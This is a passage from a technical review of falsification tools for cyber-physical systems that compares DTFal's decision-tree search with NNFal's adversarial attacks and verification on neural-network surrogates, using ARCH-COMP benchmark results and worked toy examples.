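Some competition results fit this reading. If every trial used the same $N + R$ simulations, the mean and median would be equal. In the 2026 results that Khandait and colleagues report, DTFal has a mean and median of 75 simulations both on a requirement that the car stay in second gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it and on the third-gear version. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives a mean and median of 280 on one requirement for a line of five cars and 450 on another. On other requirements the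 mean is higher than the median, for example 228 against 210, perhaps because some trials needed a second leaf or a refit.

### From a leaf to a box

Kundu and colleagues illustrate step 4 with the requirement $\square_{[0,15]}(x > 0)$ and a small tree over two inputs, phi and psi. The root tests whether phi ≤ 7.525. Its left child tests whether phi ≤ 4.18, and the left branch of that test ends in the tree's only falsifying leaf.

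DTFal starts at the leaf and moves up. Each time it leaves a left child, it adds the parent's condition. Each time it leaves a right child, it adds the negation of the parent's condition, because inputs go right when they fail the test. Both steps here are from left children, so the path explanation is

$$\text{phi} \le 4.18 \ \wedge\ \text{phi} \le 7.525$$

The second condition is redundant, so the box is phi ≤ 4.18. The explanation has no condition on psi, so DTFal draws psi from its whole allowed range.

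In a second tree for the same requirement, every leaf has a positive prediction. The leaf nearest zero is the right child of a node that tests psi ≤ 5.38, and that node is the right child of the root, which again tests phi ≤ 7.525. Two right turns give two negations:

$$\text{phi} > 7.525 \ \wedge\ \text{psi} > 5.38$$

Phi and psi usually denote an aircraft's roll and yaw, but these thresholds lie outside the F-16 benchmark's ranges, so the trees are best read as illustrations.

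Kundu and colleagues define an explanation as a condition that holds for at least one input with a negative prediction. The second tree predicts no violation anywhere, so its explanation does not meet this definition. The explanation only describes the box where the tree's predictions are lowest, and the real system may be safe throughout that box.

### A toy case with six runs

A small invented system shows how much a box can save. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1, and its robustness value is

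$$\rho(a,b) = (a-0.8)^2 + (b-0.2)^2 - 0.01$$

The value is negative inside a disc of radius 0.1 around the point (0.8, 0.2). The disc has an area of $\pi \times 0.1^2 = 0.0314$, so 3.1% of the inputs violate the requirement, and random search needs about 32 runs on average to find one.

Suppose the first sample consists of these six runs:

| Run | $a$ | $b$ | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
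| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.0025 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.16 |

None of these runs is a violation, though run 5 comes close. The best first cut is at $a = 0.6$, which reduces the variance by 0.040, compared with only 0.021 for the next best cut, at $a = 0.725$. Among runs 4 to 6, the best cut is at $b = 0.4$, which puts run 5 in its own leaf. The tree has no falsifying leaf, so DTFal takes the leaf with the value nearest zero. This is run 5's leaf, and its explanation is $a > 0.6 \wedge b \le 0.4$.

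This box covers 16% of the square and contains the entire disc, so violations make up $0.0314 / 0.16 = 19.6\%$ of it. A search inside the box needs about 5 runs on average to find a violation. In general, a box that covers a share $v$ of the input space and contains the whole failing region raises the hit rate by a factor of $1/v$, which is 6.25 here.

Counting the initial sample of $N$ runs reduces the saving. The total is about $N + 5$ runs, which is fewer than random search's 32 only if $N$ is below 27. A random sample of 27 runs has a 58% chance of containing a violation, in which case the tree isn't needed to find a first counterexample.

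A sensible user would stop as soon as any run fails, whether in the first sample or in the box. With $p$ for the share of violations in the whole square, the expected cost is then

$$\frac{1 - (1-p)^N}{p} + \frac{(1-p)^N}{0.196}$$

The left term is the expected number of runs spent on the first sample. The right term is the chance that the sample contains no violation, multiplied by the five or so runs needed in the box. The total is about 18 runs with $N = 20$ and about 26 with $N = 50$. Fitting the tree early saves more runs if the early tree gives an equally good box.

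A smaller sample may well give a worse tree. Without run 5, the tree still cuts at $a = 0.6$, but the lowest run is now run 4, and CART can separate it from run 6 equally well at $a = 0.8$ or $b = 0.55$. The cut at $a = 0.8$ divides the disc in half and leaves a box in which 7.9% of inputs fail, so finding a failure takes an expected 13 runs. The cut at $b = 0.55$ keeps the whole disc in a box where 14.3% of inputs fail, which reduces the expected number to 7. Scikit-learn would choose between the two cuts at random.

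The choice of $R$ also involves a trade-off. In the good box, the chance that every run misses the disc is 11% with ten runs and 1.3% with twenty. But if DTFal finishes all $R$ runs before checking, setting $R = 20$ uses all twenty simulations even when five would have been enough. With $N = 20$ and $R = 20$, the pseudocode uses at least 40 simulations on a problem that random search solves in 32 on average.

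Similarly, random search should need fewer simulations than DTFal on AFC29, an easy benchmark that limits how far the air-fuel ratio in an engine may stray from its target. Kundu and colleagues found that 7.95% of random runs violated this limit, so random search should need about 13 simulations on average, while DTFal used 21. On problems this easy, DTFal's initial sample takes more simulations than the tree can save.

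### What the tree adds when its leaves are pure

DTFal uses the default settings of scikit-learn's *DecisionTreeRegressor*, which, according to its documentation, give "fully grown and unpruned trees". All the runs in a leaf of such a tree have the same robustness value.

A falsifying leaf can exist only if the sample already contains a violation, whatever the size of the tree. This is because a leaf's prediction is the mean of its runs' robustness values, and a mean can be negative only if at least one of those values is negative. Kundu and colleagues do not discuss this consequence. If all the robustness values differ, each pure leaf holds exactly one run, so every violating run has its own falsifying leaf. The falsifying leaves then correspond exactly to the violations that the simulator has already found.

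The tree therefore predicts a violation only in regions where the simulator has already found one. If the first $N$ runs include a violation, DTFal has a counterexample before it builds the tree, and the tree can only help find more. If they include none, the tree has no falsifying leaf, and DTFal searches the box around the run with the lowest robustness value.

This limit arises because each leaf predicts a constant, so the tree can never predict a value below the lowest in its data. A surrogate with slopes, such as a neural network or a tree with a linear formula in each leaf, can extend a downward trend and predict a negative value beyond the last safe run. That prediction may well be wrong, but it can direct the search to a place that a constant leaf would not single out.

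According to the documentation, a larger minimum leaf size can smooth a regression tree. This changes which box DTFal searches but doesn't remove the limit. If the toy tree had to keep at least three runs in every leaf, it would stop after the cut at $a = 0.6$. The leaf with the mean nearest zero would then average 0.084, and its box would cover everything with $a > 0.6$. Violations make up 7.9% of that box, so the search would take 13 runs on average instead of 5. In exchange, one lucky near miss would have less effect on the choice of box, because the choice would depend on the average of three runs.

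In the default setting, only local search around the worst run so far remains. This is reasonable, and the toy case shows that it can help, but it does not obviously need a tree. A simpler program could sort the runs, take the lowest and sample near it.

The tree may have an advantage because of the shape of its box. "Near" is hard to define when there are many inputs and some hardly matter. CART cuts first on the inputs that explain most of the variation, so the box tends to be narrow in those inputs and wide in the rest. In the chasing-cars benchmark, the constrained input signal has 20 segments each for throttle and brake, or 40 numbers. If each cut halves its group, a sample of 500 runs allows about nine cuts before a group contains only one run. The box then restricts at most nine of the 40 numbers and leaves the rest free. If the restricted numbers are the ones that matter, this is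 far better than a small cube around the worst run, which would hold all 40 numbers close to values that may be irrelevant.

However, only the early cuts are based on much data. The last cuts on a path separate groups of two or three runs, where almost any input can appear to explain the difference. With two runs, every input whose value differs separates them perfectly, so the choice among those inputs is down to chance. Some sides of the final box are therefore informative and others are due to chance, and the explanation doesn't show which are which.

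To test how much the tree contributes, one could keep the same $N$ and $R$, replace the tree's box with an equally large box centred on the lowest run, and compare the falsification rates. Kundu and colleagues do not report this comparison, so their results measure only the procedure as a whole.

Refitting moves the search only towards low robustness values it has already found. If the $R$ new runs contain no violation, the next tree again has no falsifying leaf, and DTFal moves to the box around whichever run is now lowest. That works when robustness falls steadily towards a failure. If the lowest run lies in a dip that never reaches zero, the new runs go into the same dip and miss the real failure elsewhere. DTFal explores broadly only in the first $N$ runs, so using a few of the $R$ runs for random inputs outside the chosen boxes would be a safeguard.

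### Results on 37 problems

Kundu and colleagues tested DTFal on 37 requirements for nine cyber-physical systems and five synthetic models. The systems range from a bouncing ball and a pair of water tanks to an automatic transmission and the F-16. Each test ran the tool ten times with a limit of one hour and 6 GB of memory. DTFal had to find one counterexample and could refit its tree at most once. The reported times include generating the system runs and fitting the tree.

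DTFal falsified 33 of the 37 requirements, 32 of them in all ten runs. It falsified the remaining one, SB1 from the synthetic models, in five runs. It timed out on the other four: CC4 for the chasing cars, AT1 for the transmission, and SB2 and SB5 among the synthetic models, which are neural networks with memory. NNFal falsified 14 of the 37, though it cannot handle many of the others at all.

The 33 successes do not say which of DTFal's two situations produced them, because Kundu and colleagues do not report how often the first sample already contained a violation. The times give some hints. Navigation, a benchmark with linear dynamics, has three requirements of very different difficulty:

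| Requirement | Random runs that fail | First sample (s) | Fitting (s) | Search (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAV3 | 2.77% | 2.88 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| NAV2 | 0.07% | 14 | 0.75 | 1.80 |
| NAV1 | 0.003% | 133.33 | 12.95 | 1.83 |

(Kundu and colleagues say that they estimated these shares from 2,000 simulations, but one failure in 2,000 is already 0.05%, so the figure for NAV1 must come from a larger sample.)

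The first sample took longer when violations were rarer, while the search inside the boxes stayed under two seconds. Fitting took over 300 times as long for NAV1 as for NAV3. Since CART's fitting time grows only a little faster than the number of runs, the NAV1 sample was probably around a hundred times larger, or more. At a failure share of 0.003%, random search needs about 33,000 runs to find one violation. It seems likely that $N$ had to grow until the sample contained a violation or something very close to one, and that random sampling accounted for much of the progress toward finding a violation.

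The adaptive cruise control benchmark, ACC1, is better evidence that searching near the worst run helps. Five cars drive in a line and must stay in order, so the robustness value is the smallest gap between neighbours at any moment. DTFal succeeded in all ten trials on this benchmark, and its first samples alone are unlikely to explain that. None of 2,000 random runs violated the requirement, so the true share of violating runs is unlikely to be above 0.15%. Even at 0.15%, a first sample of 500 runs would contain a violation only 53% of the time, and the probability that all ten samples would contain one is about 0.2%.

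The size of the ACC1 samples is not public, but fitting took 0.007 seconds, which suggests they were small. Some of the ten successes therefore probably came from searching next to a near miss. That method suits this requirement well, because the smallest gap shrinks gradually as two cars approach, so a run with a small gap is a good place to look for a collision.

The method has little chance on AT1, the speed limit of 120 from the first section, which even full throttle throughout barely breaks. In the competition's constrained format, inputs may change every five seconds, so four throttle values and four brake values matter. If all eight must lie in the most extreme tenth of their ranges, the failing region is one hundred-millionth of the input space, and reaching it by halving one input's range at a time takes about 27 halvings. A tree fitted to 1,000 random runs allows about ten halvings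 before a box holds a single run. If each search adds 100 runs to the box, the refitted tree gains about seven more. One refit is therefore not enough, and a larger $N$ barely helps, because doubling the sample adds just one halving.

The timeout on CC4 is harder to diagnose, and Kundu and colleagues report it without giving a cause. CC4 requires that, at every moment in the first 65 seconds, the last two cars will begin a five-second stretch of staying at least 8 apart within the next 30 seconds. The nested minima and maxima in its robustness value may hide which inputs matter, as in the scale problem, and the input signal has 40 numbers.

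### One counterexample or fifty

DTFal is more convincing as a way to collect many counterexamples. On the F-16 benchmark, it found one after 400 simulations and 513 seconds. When Kundu and colleagues asked for 50, it took 500 simulations and 650 seconds, so the aircraft hit the ground in about half of the 100 extra simulations.

Additional counterexamples take few runs to find because of the pure-leaf argument. Once the data contain a violating run, the tree has a leaf whose box contains that run, so the box holds at least one true counterexample. If the robustness value changes smoothly nearby, many of the run's neighbours violate the requirement too. In the toy case, collecting 50 violations would take about 1,590 random runs over the whole square and about 255 in the box, so the runs used for the first sample soon matter little.

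DTFal took 537 seconds on average to find a single counterexample in the main F-16 test, of which it spent 470 generating the first sample, 0.2 fitting the tree and 67 searching its boxes. At about 1.3 seconds per simulation, that is roughly 370 runs before the first tree and 50 after it. Fitting is fast enough that DTFal could refit the tree after every simulation, although in the pseudocode it refits only after searching all the selected leaves.

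Kundu and colleagues also found that, on most of their other benchmarks, generating more than 50 counterexamples took little more time, and few more simulations, than generating one. With NNFal, each new counterexample requires another computationally intensive attack on the network.

Several of DTFal's fifty counterexamples may come from the same fault, because it draws them from a few boxes and stops as soon as it has enough. It may never visit some of the falsifying leaves. For example, fifty crashes from one corner of the F-16's range of starting angles could all have the same cause. They can still help an engineer see how far a failing region extends or check whether a fix removes all of it. Taking a few counterexamples from each leaf would be a better way to find different kinds of failure. Kundu and colleagues do not measure how varied their counterexamples are.

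### Choosing N and R

Kundu and colleagues chose $N$ and $R$ by trial and error, keeping both as small as possible while making sure that DTFal still succeeded. Khandait and colleagues report that the 2025 and 2026 competition entries used the same procedure.

This makes the reported simulation totals optimistic, because they leave out the simulations used to try other values of $N$ and $R$. The procedure also assumes that a counterexample exists, and a new system may not have one. An engineer testing such a system therefore cannot count on lowering $N$ until DTFal only just succeeds. If DTFal fails, the engineer does not know whether $N$ was too small or the system is safe.

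A guess at the share $p$ of inputs that fail gives a rough guide to the sample size $N$. A random sample contains at least one violation with 95% probability when $N$ is about $3/p$. That is around 940 runs for the two-tank requirement TT1, where the share is 0.32%, and 100,000 for NAV1. A user who can run $3/p$ simulations does not need DTFal to find a first counterexample. With a smaller sample, the user has to hope that the run with the lowest robustness lies close to a failure, which depends on the shape of the robustness function as well as $p$.

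Allowing more refits would make the method less sensitive to $N$. The tests allowed one refit, so each trial fitted at most two trees. With a smaller first sample and many refits, DTFal would behave more like the optimisers in the first section, with each round starting from the best run so far. The algorithm already permits this, and when simulations are slow, it seems a better use of the budget than a large random sample.

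### Inputs and systems it can handle

DTFal accepts only piecewise-constant input signals with intervals of equal length, and the user must know the allowed range of each input. Dividing the signals into more intervals adds columns to the data, so the tree can split on more variables but is still fitted to the same number of runs.

The system must also be deterministic. Some of the benchmark models are not, because their equations allow but do not require a switch between modes while a condition holds. Kundu and colleagues made these models deterministic by forcing each switch as soon as its condition becomes true and removing random choices from the updates that follow. DTFal therefore cannot find violations that occur only when a switch happens later, because the modified models never produce them.

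Determinism matters for fitting the tree as well as for replaying a counterexample. With a pure leaf, a single run decides the prediction for a whole box. If the simulator included random wind gusts or sensor noise, one unusual run could create a falsifying leaf in a region that is nearly always safe, or hide a dangerous region. Larger leaves would average out some of this noise but make the boxes wider. A user could also run each input several times and fit the tree to the average or lowest value, but this would require more simulations.

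## NNFal: attacking a neural-network copy of the same system

NNFal, the other method in FlexiFal, trains a neural network to imitate the system and then searches the network for a violation. It is the older of the two, and *ARCH-COMP 2023 Category Report* (Menghi, Arcaini and colleagues, 2023) lists it as a new entrant in that year's competition. Researchers already have many fast algorithms for making neural networks fail, and if a network copies the system closely enough, those algorithms can find the system's failures too.

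### Training the copy

The network takes an initial state $x_0$, the values of the input signal $u$ in each of its $k$ intervals, and a time $t$. It returns a prediction of the state at that time:

$$N(x_0, u, t) \approx \mathcal{M}(x_0, u, t)$$

The training data come from random runs, as they do for the tree, but each run supplies one row per time step instead of a single row with a robustness value, so the tables are very large. Kundu and colleagues used 8.2 million rows for the two tanks and 33.3 million for the chasing cars. They rescaled every input column to between 0 and 1 so that quantities with large values would not dominate the training.

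The networks have five to seven hidden ReLU layers, most often with 512, 256, 128, 64 and 32 neurons. Training minimises the mean squared error. For six of the ten systems, it stops when the error on held-out data has not improved for five passes through the training set. For the two tanks, the navigation benchmark, the transmission and a synthetic model, Kundu and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes and kept the network with the lowest training error, which gives less protection against overfitting.

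They started with small networks and enlarged them until NNFal performed well on a fixed set of falsification problems. If that set included the requirements in the published results, those results overstate how well NNFal would do on a new problem. DTFal's results are similarly inflated because its sample sizes were tuned.

### Looking for one bad moment

A reachability specification has an input set $\mathcal{I}$ and an unsafe set $\mathcal{U}$. NNFal looks for a point in $\mathcal{I}$ for which the network predicts a state in $\mathcal{U}$. In the two-tank requirement TT1, $\mathcal{I}$ contains every pair of an allowed starting state and a time from 0 to 10 seconds, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the rectangle with $x_1$ between 0 and 0.40 and $x_2$ between −0.5 and −0.465.

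NNFal handles the "always" operator by treating time $t$ as another input variable and searching for a single moment when the requirement is violated, rather than taking a minimum over all moments. This works for requirements of the form "never enter this set", because being in the set at any one moment violates them.

It does not work for CC2, which requires that, at every moment in the first 70 seconds, the last two chasing cars will be at least 15 apart at some point in the next 30 seconds. A violation requires the gap to stay below 15 for 30 consecutive seconds, but one prediction covers only one moment. NNFal cannot attempt 13 of the 37 requirements because a reachability specification cannot express their STL formulas.

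### What excluding a point can achieve

When the search returns a point $(x_c, u_c, t_c)$, NNFal simulates the real system from $x_c$ with the signal $u_c$. If the run never enters $\mathcal{U}$, NNFal removes the point from $\mathcal{I}$ and searches the same network again.

Removing the point stops a deterministic search from returning it repeatedly, but it does little else, because a network's errors cover regions. Suppose the network wrongly predicts a violation whenever a rescaled input lies between 0.60 and 0.62. That interval contains about 335,000 single-precision numbers. If the error region spans such an interval in each of three inputs, it contains about $4 \times 10^{16}$ spurious points, and NNFal removes them one at a time. A search that starts from random points would almost never return to exactly the same point, even if it were not removed.

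Success after an exclusion therefore depends on the next search reaching a different region where the network is accurate. In the published tests, successful trials needed at most nine exclusions and often none. These low counts may mean that the networks were accurate near the violations. But they cover only successful trials, so trials with many spurious hits may have run out of time and been left out.

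Excluding a small box around the spurious point would force the search to move on, but it might also exclude a real violation. It would be better to train the network on the simulation from the failed check, which gives the true states where the network is wrong. NNFal doesn't use these states. Training a new network could take hours, but continuing to train the existing one, with extra weight on the new simulation, might take only minutes.

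### Turning the requirement into a labelling problem

Most adversarial attacks target classifiers. Given an image that a network labels correctly, they search for a small change that makes the label wrong. Finding one shows that the network is not locally robust at that image. This kind of attack doesn't directly apply to a network that predicts the state of two tanks, because that network doesn't output labels.

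Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, solved this problem by adding layers before and after the network, so that the enlarged network labels each input as "violation" or "no violation". NNFal uses their tool, DNNF, which works as follows:

1. **Negate the requirement.** DNNF writes the negation as alternatives joined by "or", each of which is a list of linear inequalities joined by "and". Each alternative becomes a separate problem, and solving any of them breaks the requirement. TT1 gives one problem with four inequalities. ACC1, which requires five cars to stay in order, gives four problems, one for each pair of neighbours.
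2. **Write the inequalities as a matrix.** Let $v$ be the list of the network's outputs followed by its inputs. Each alternative then has the form $Av \le b$. For a strict inequality, DNNF lowers the constant to the next number that the computer can represent.
3. **Add a layer in front.** If input $i$ ranges from $l_i$ to $r_i$, the new layer computes $x_i = l_i + (r_i - l_i)z_i$. The search can then work with variables $z_i$ that all run from 0 to 1.
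4. **Carry the inputs forward.** DNNF copies $x$ past the original network, so that the final layers can test conditions on inputs as well as outputs.
5. **Add two layers behind.** The first has one ReLU neuron per inequality and computes $h = \max(0, Av - b)$. A neuron is 0 when its inequality holds and positive otherwise. The second layer has two outputs, the sum $s$ of these neurons and the constant 0.
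6. **Pose the local robustness problem.** The label is "no violation" when $s > 0$ and "violation" when $s = 0$. The new requirement is that every $z$ in the unit cube gets the label "no violation".

For TT1, the added neurons give

$$s = \max(0, -x_1) + \max(0, x_1 - 0.40) + \max(0, -0.5 - x_2) + \max(0, x_2 + 0.465)$$

If the network predicts $x_1 = 0.55$ and $x_2 = -0.40$, then $s = 0.15 + 0.065 = 0.215$, the sum of the predicted state's distances to the unsafe rectangle along the two axes. An attack that lowers $s$ moves the predicted state towards the rectangle, and $s$ reaches 0 when the state is inside.

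Perturbations in this problem can be large. The unit cube consists of all points within 0.5 of its centre in every coordinate, so an attack can move anywhere in the allowed input space.

Shriver and colleagues prove that the network meets the original requirement exactly when it meets all the new ones. The reduction therefore creates no spurious counterexamples, and the spurious ones that NNFal finds come from differences between the network and the real system.

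$s$ probably makes such spurious hits more common because it is 0 everywhere in the unsafe set, so nothing pushes an attack further in once it crosses the edge. At the edge, even a small prediction error can make a safe run look like a violation. Targeting a slightly smaller unsafe set would leave a margin for error, but it would miss violations that barely enter the original set.

DNNF currently accepts only input sets that are boxes or unions of boxes. The allowed ranges in NNFal form a box, but removing a point leaves a set that is no longer a box. For $n$ inputs, a user can describe this set as a union of up to $2n$ boxes, each requiring one input to be above or below its value at the excluded point. Each box then becomes a separate problem with new starting points, which may help the search more than excluding the point does.

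### FGSM, PGD and one step by hand

The simplest attack here is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For an input $x$ with the correct label $y$, it computes

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which rises as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the slope of the loss with respect to each input. FGSM uses only the signs of these slopes, so it moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

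Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues popularised as an attack, takes many smaller steps from a random starting point:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ moves any input that has left its allowed range back to the nearest limit. The basic iterative method (BIM) uses the same loop without the random start.

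In DNNF's problems the correct label is always "no violation", and raising its loss is the same as lowering $s$. A PGD step therefore becomes

$$z^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(z^{(k)} - \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_z s(z^{(k)})\big)\Big)$$

The invented network from the discussion of exact trees illustrates a step. Its inputs range from 0 to 2, and its output is $y = 3 - 2\max(0, x_1 - x_2) - \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. If the output must stay above 0, then $s = \max(0, y)$. The added front layer is $x = 2z$.

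Let PGD start at $z = (0.60, 0.05)$, which means $x = (1.2, 0.1)$. Both hidden neurons are on, so $y = 4 - 3x_1 + x_2 = 0.5$. The slopes with respect to $z_1$ and $z_2$ are −6 and 2, and their signs are −1 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the step is

$$(0.60,\ 0.05) - 0.1 \times (-1,\ 1) = (0.70,\ -0.05) \ \xrightarrow{\ \Pi\ }\ (0.70,\ 0)$$

The new input is $x = (1.4, 0)$, where the output is $4 - 4.2 = -0.2$. Now $s = 0$, and PGD has found a violation in one step.

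The attack would fail if it started from $z = (0.1, 0.3)$. Both hidden neurons are off there, so the output is 3, both slopes are 0, and PGD doesn't move. About 6% of this network's inputs lie in that flat region. The usual remedy is to restart from another random point. Shriver and colleagues restarted PGD until it succeeded or time ran out, and they think the restarts explain much of its success in their tests.

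Kundu and colleagues tried the PGD, FGSM, BIM and DDN attacks. PGD was the fastest, and they report attack times only for PGD.

### Why a tree has no slope to follow

These attacks need gradients, which a black-box simulator does not provide. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues write that falsification tools usually search without derivatives partly because the robustness value contains nested minima and maxima. A network's gradient, by contrast, takes only slightly longer to compute than its prediction. The function NNFal searches still has kinks and local minima, but it no longer contains a minimum over time.

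A decision tree predicts the same value throughout each box, so its gradient is zero inside the boxes and undefined on their edges. Every starting point is therefore like $z = (0.1, 0.3)$ in the example above. Some attacks use only queries and could run on a tree, but they are unnecessary because a program can find the tree's exact minimum by listing the leaves and picking the one with the lowest value.

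The network's slopes can also extend a trend beyond the training data, which a tree's constant leaves cannot do. Kundu and colleagues report that NNFal's counterexamples did not appear in its training data. This is weak evidence that the network extrapolated, because almost any randomly chosen input would also be absent from that data.

### Nnenum and exhaustive search

NNFal can also pass the network to a verifier, a tool that tries to determine whether any violation exists. Kundu and colleagues tested three verifiers and report results for the fastest, Nnenum. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes Nnenum's method.

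Nnenum passes the whole input set through the network, one neuron at a time. If a neuron is on for part of the set and off for the rest, Nnenum splits the set in two and follows both parts. As in the exact conversion of a network into a tree, the network is linear on each final part, so linear programming can determine whether any input in that part leads to the unsafe set.

In the invented network, the two neurons split the input square into four pieces. On the piece where both neurons are on, linear programming finds the minimum output, −2, at $x = (2, 0)$. Nnenum needs no starting point and cannot get stuck in a flat region.

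As with exact trees, the number of pieces can double with every hidden neuron. Bak and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a set of networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. With a limit of ten minutes per problem, the method solved about 120 of 180 problems when it followed each branch to the end before starting the next, compared with about 90 when it worked through the layers in parallel. Most of the gain came from finding violations sooner. With further improvements, the method solved all 180 within the same limit on a laptop. Later versions can also use coarser approximations of the sets and remain complete, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

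NNFal's usual network has 992 hidden neurons, more than three times as many as an ACAS Xu network, which makes Nnenum more likely to time out. Nnenum may still work, because the actual number of pieces is often far below the limit.

Shriver and colleagues found that attacks handle large networks better than verifiers do. On 100 problems about networks that steer a car from camera images, attacks found 82 violations, including all 33 that the verifiers found. On the much smaller ACAS Xu networks, the verifier Neurify was often faster than the attacks. Their tests did not include Nnenum. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) reports that a sampling method without gradients found most ACAS Xu violations orders of magnitude faster than Nnenum, so exhaustive search is not necessarily the best way to find violations in small networks.

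Unlike DNNF, nnenum can prove that a network has no violations. Such a proof has limited value for NNFal because it applies only to the network, and the real system may still fail. It would, however, show that searching the same network further is pointless and that the network needs retraining.

### DTFal against NNFal

DTFal falsified 33 requirements overall and NNFal falsified 14, but this comparison exaggerates the gap because it includes 13 requirements that NNFal cannot attempt. On the 24 requirements that both methods support, DTFal falsified 23 and NNFal falsified 14. Both methods falsified 13 of these 24, DTFal alone falsified 10, and NNFal alone falsified one.

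The table shows the average time of the successful trials in seconds, with the number of successes out of ten in brackets. NNFal's times exclude the time spent training the network.

| Requirement | DTFal | NNFal with PGD | NNFal with Nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|
| TT1 (two tanks) | 7.12 (10) | 151.12 (10) | 2.04 (10) |
| TT2 (two tanks) | 1.85 (10) | 996.91 (10) | 4.26 (10) |
| NAV1 (navigation) | 148.11 (10) | 1,096.32 (5) | timeout |
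| ACC1 (cruise control) | 1.47 (10) | 0.49 (10) | 1.77 (10) |
| CC1 (chasing cars) | 95.34 (10) | 23.65 (10) | 25.57 (10) |
| AT1 (transmission) | timeout | 72.54 (1) | 143.24 (1) |

Kundu and colleagues conclude that DTFal is more effective. The success counts support this, but the times are less clear. On the 13 requirements that both methods falsified, DTFal was faster than PGD on eight, but faster than the better of PGD and Nnenum on only six. One of NNFal's seven wins, on AT6c, is doubtful because NNFal succeeded in only two of ten trials.

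An average over successful trials also leaves out the time spent on failed ones. On NAV1, PGD succeeded half the time. If its failed trials ran to the one-hour limit, a user who kept trying would wait about 4,700 seconds on average for a counterexample, compared with 148 for DTFal.

The share of random runs that violate a requirement is a poor predictor of how hard it is for PGD. Random runs violate TT2 more often than TT1 (0.83% against 0.32%), yet PGD took over six times as long on TT2. On ACC1, where random sampling found no violation, PGD's search took 0.09 seconds. PGD's speed depends on whether the network slopes towards the unsafe set from most starting points, which is only partly determined by the size of that set. On ACC1 the gap shrinks gradually, which makes near misses useful to DTFal and probably helps PGD too, because it follows slopes.

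Nnenum was faster than PGD on all four two-tank requirements, but it timed out on NAV1 and NAV2, where PGD had some success. Kundu and colleagues recommend having both available because their strengths complement each other.

AT1, the car's speed limit, is the one requirement that only NNFal falsified. A gradient can lead directly to the small region of the input space that DTFal's repeated halving did not reach. PGD's search took just 0.1 seconds in its successful trial, so NNFal is likely limited by the network's accuracy rather than by the search for candidates. Full throttle throughout barely exceeds the limit, so a speed error of even 0.2% can produce a false alarm or hide the violation. NNFal succeeded in only one of ten trials, which makes it unreliable for this requirement.

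The ten requirements that NNFal failed to falsify include F-16 and both fuel-control requirements it supports. PGD ran out of memory on six of the ten and out of time on the other four. Three of the six are transmission requirements that are poorly suited to a search for one bad moment. For example, AT6a, as Menghi and colleagues write it, requires the car's speed to stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds if engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds. A violation needs a high car speed at one moment and a low engine speed throughout, but a single prediction can establish only the high car speed.

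### When the network pays for itself

Training a network took between 0.1 and 4.3 hours, depending on the system. NNFal's times exclude this training, while DTFal's include fitting each tree. This is reasonable for a user who already has a network that can be used for many requirements. A user without one needs to know how many requirements it takes for NNFal to make up for the training time.

On CC1, NNFal with PGD saves $95.34 - 23.65 = 71.69$ seconds compared with DTFal. Training the network took 0.7 hours, or 2,520 seconds, so the network would pay for itself at the 36th requirement of similar difficulty:

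$$\frac{2520}{71.69} \approx 35.2$$

Generating the training data took another 743 seconds, which moves the break-even point to the 46th requirement. The chasing-cars benchmark has six requirements, and NNFal supports two of them. The training ran on a different computer with a more powerful graphics processor, and the total excludes time spent on any networks that Kundu and colleagues trained and rejected.

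On the two tanks, training the network is very unlikely to save time overall. DTFal falsified all four requirements in a total of 12.65 seconds, and NNFal with Nnenum took 11.68. NNFal was about one second faster, but its network took 4.3 hours to train.

DTFal could also reuse its data more than these figures assume, because a stored run can be scored against a new requirement without simulating it again. On CC1, fitting the tree took 15.48 seconds and searching its boxes took 7.53, a total of 23.01 seconds. If a stored sample suited the next requirement and scoring it took little time, DTFal would be about as fast as NNFal, and NNFal might never make up the time spent training its network.

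The comparison changes when simulations are slow, because the number of runs then matters more than training time. DTFal needed about 170 simulations on CC1, at roughly half a second each. Generating data for the network took 743 seconds, equivalent to about 1,600 simulations at that rate. After that, NNFal needs only one more simulation per requirement if its first counterexample is real. If DTFal takes a fresh sample each time, NNFal would use fewer simulations in total from about the tenth requirement. If DTFal reuses its first sample and simulates only inside the boxes, it needs about 16 new runs per requirement, and NNFal would need nearly 100 requirements to match its total.

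## Neural networks as the system under test

NNFal uses a neural network as a stand-in for a physical system, so an input that makes the network fail is a counterexample only if it makes the system fail too. Sometimes the network is itself the system under test, for example when it steers a drone or labels images. Any input that makes the network violate its requirement is then a real counterexample.

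### Networks trained on safe runs

Kundu and colleagues tested DTFal on five such networks, SB1 to SB5. Each is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a signal step by step and keeps a memory between steps, so its output at second 20 can depend on its input at second 2. FalBenchGen, a program Yan and colleagues published in 2025, generated all five to ease a shortage of falsification benchmarks.

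According to Khandait and colleagues, FalBenchGen trains each LSTM on input and output signals that satisfy a particular STL formula. If that formula is the requirement, the training data contain no violations, so any violation is an error the network makes on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Inputs close to one that triggers such an error need not come near to violating the requirement, whereas more throttle brings a car steadily closer to breaking a speed limit.

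The table gives DTFal's results over ten trials, with times averaged over the successful ones. Each input count is the total number of variables that Kundu and colleagues list minus the number of outputs in the formula.

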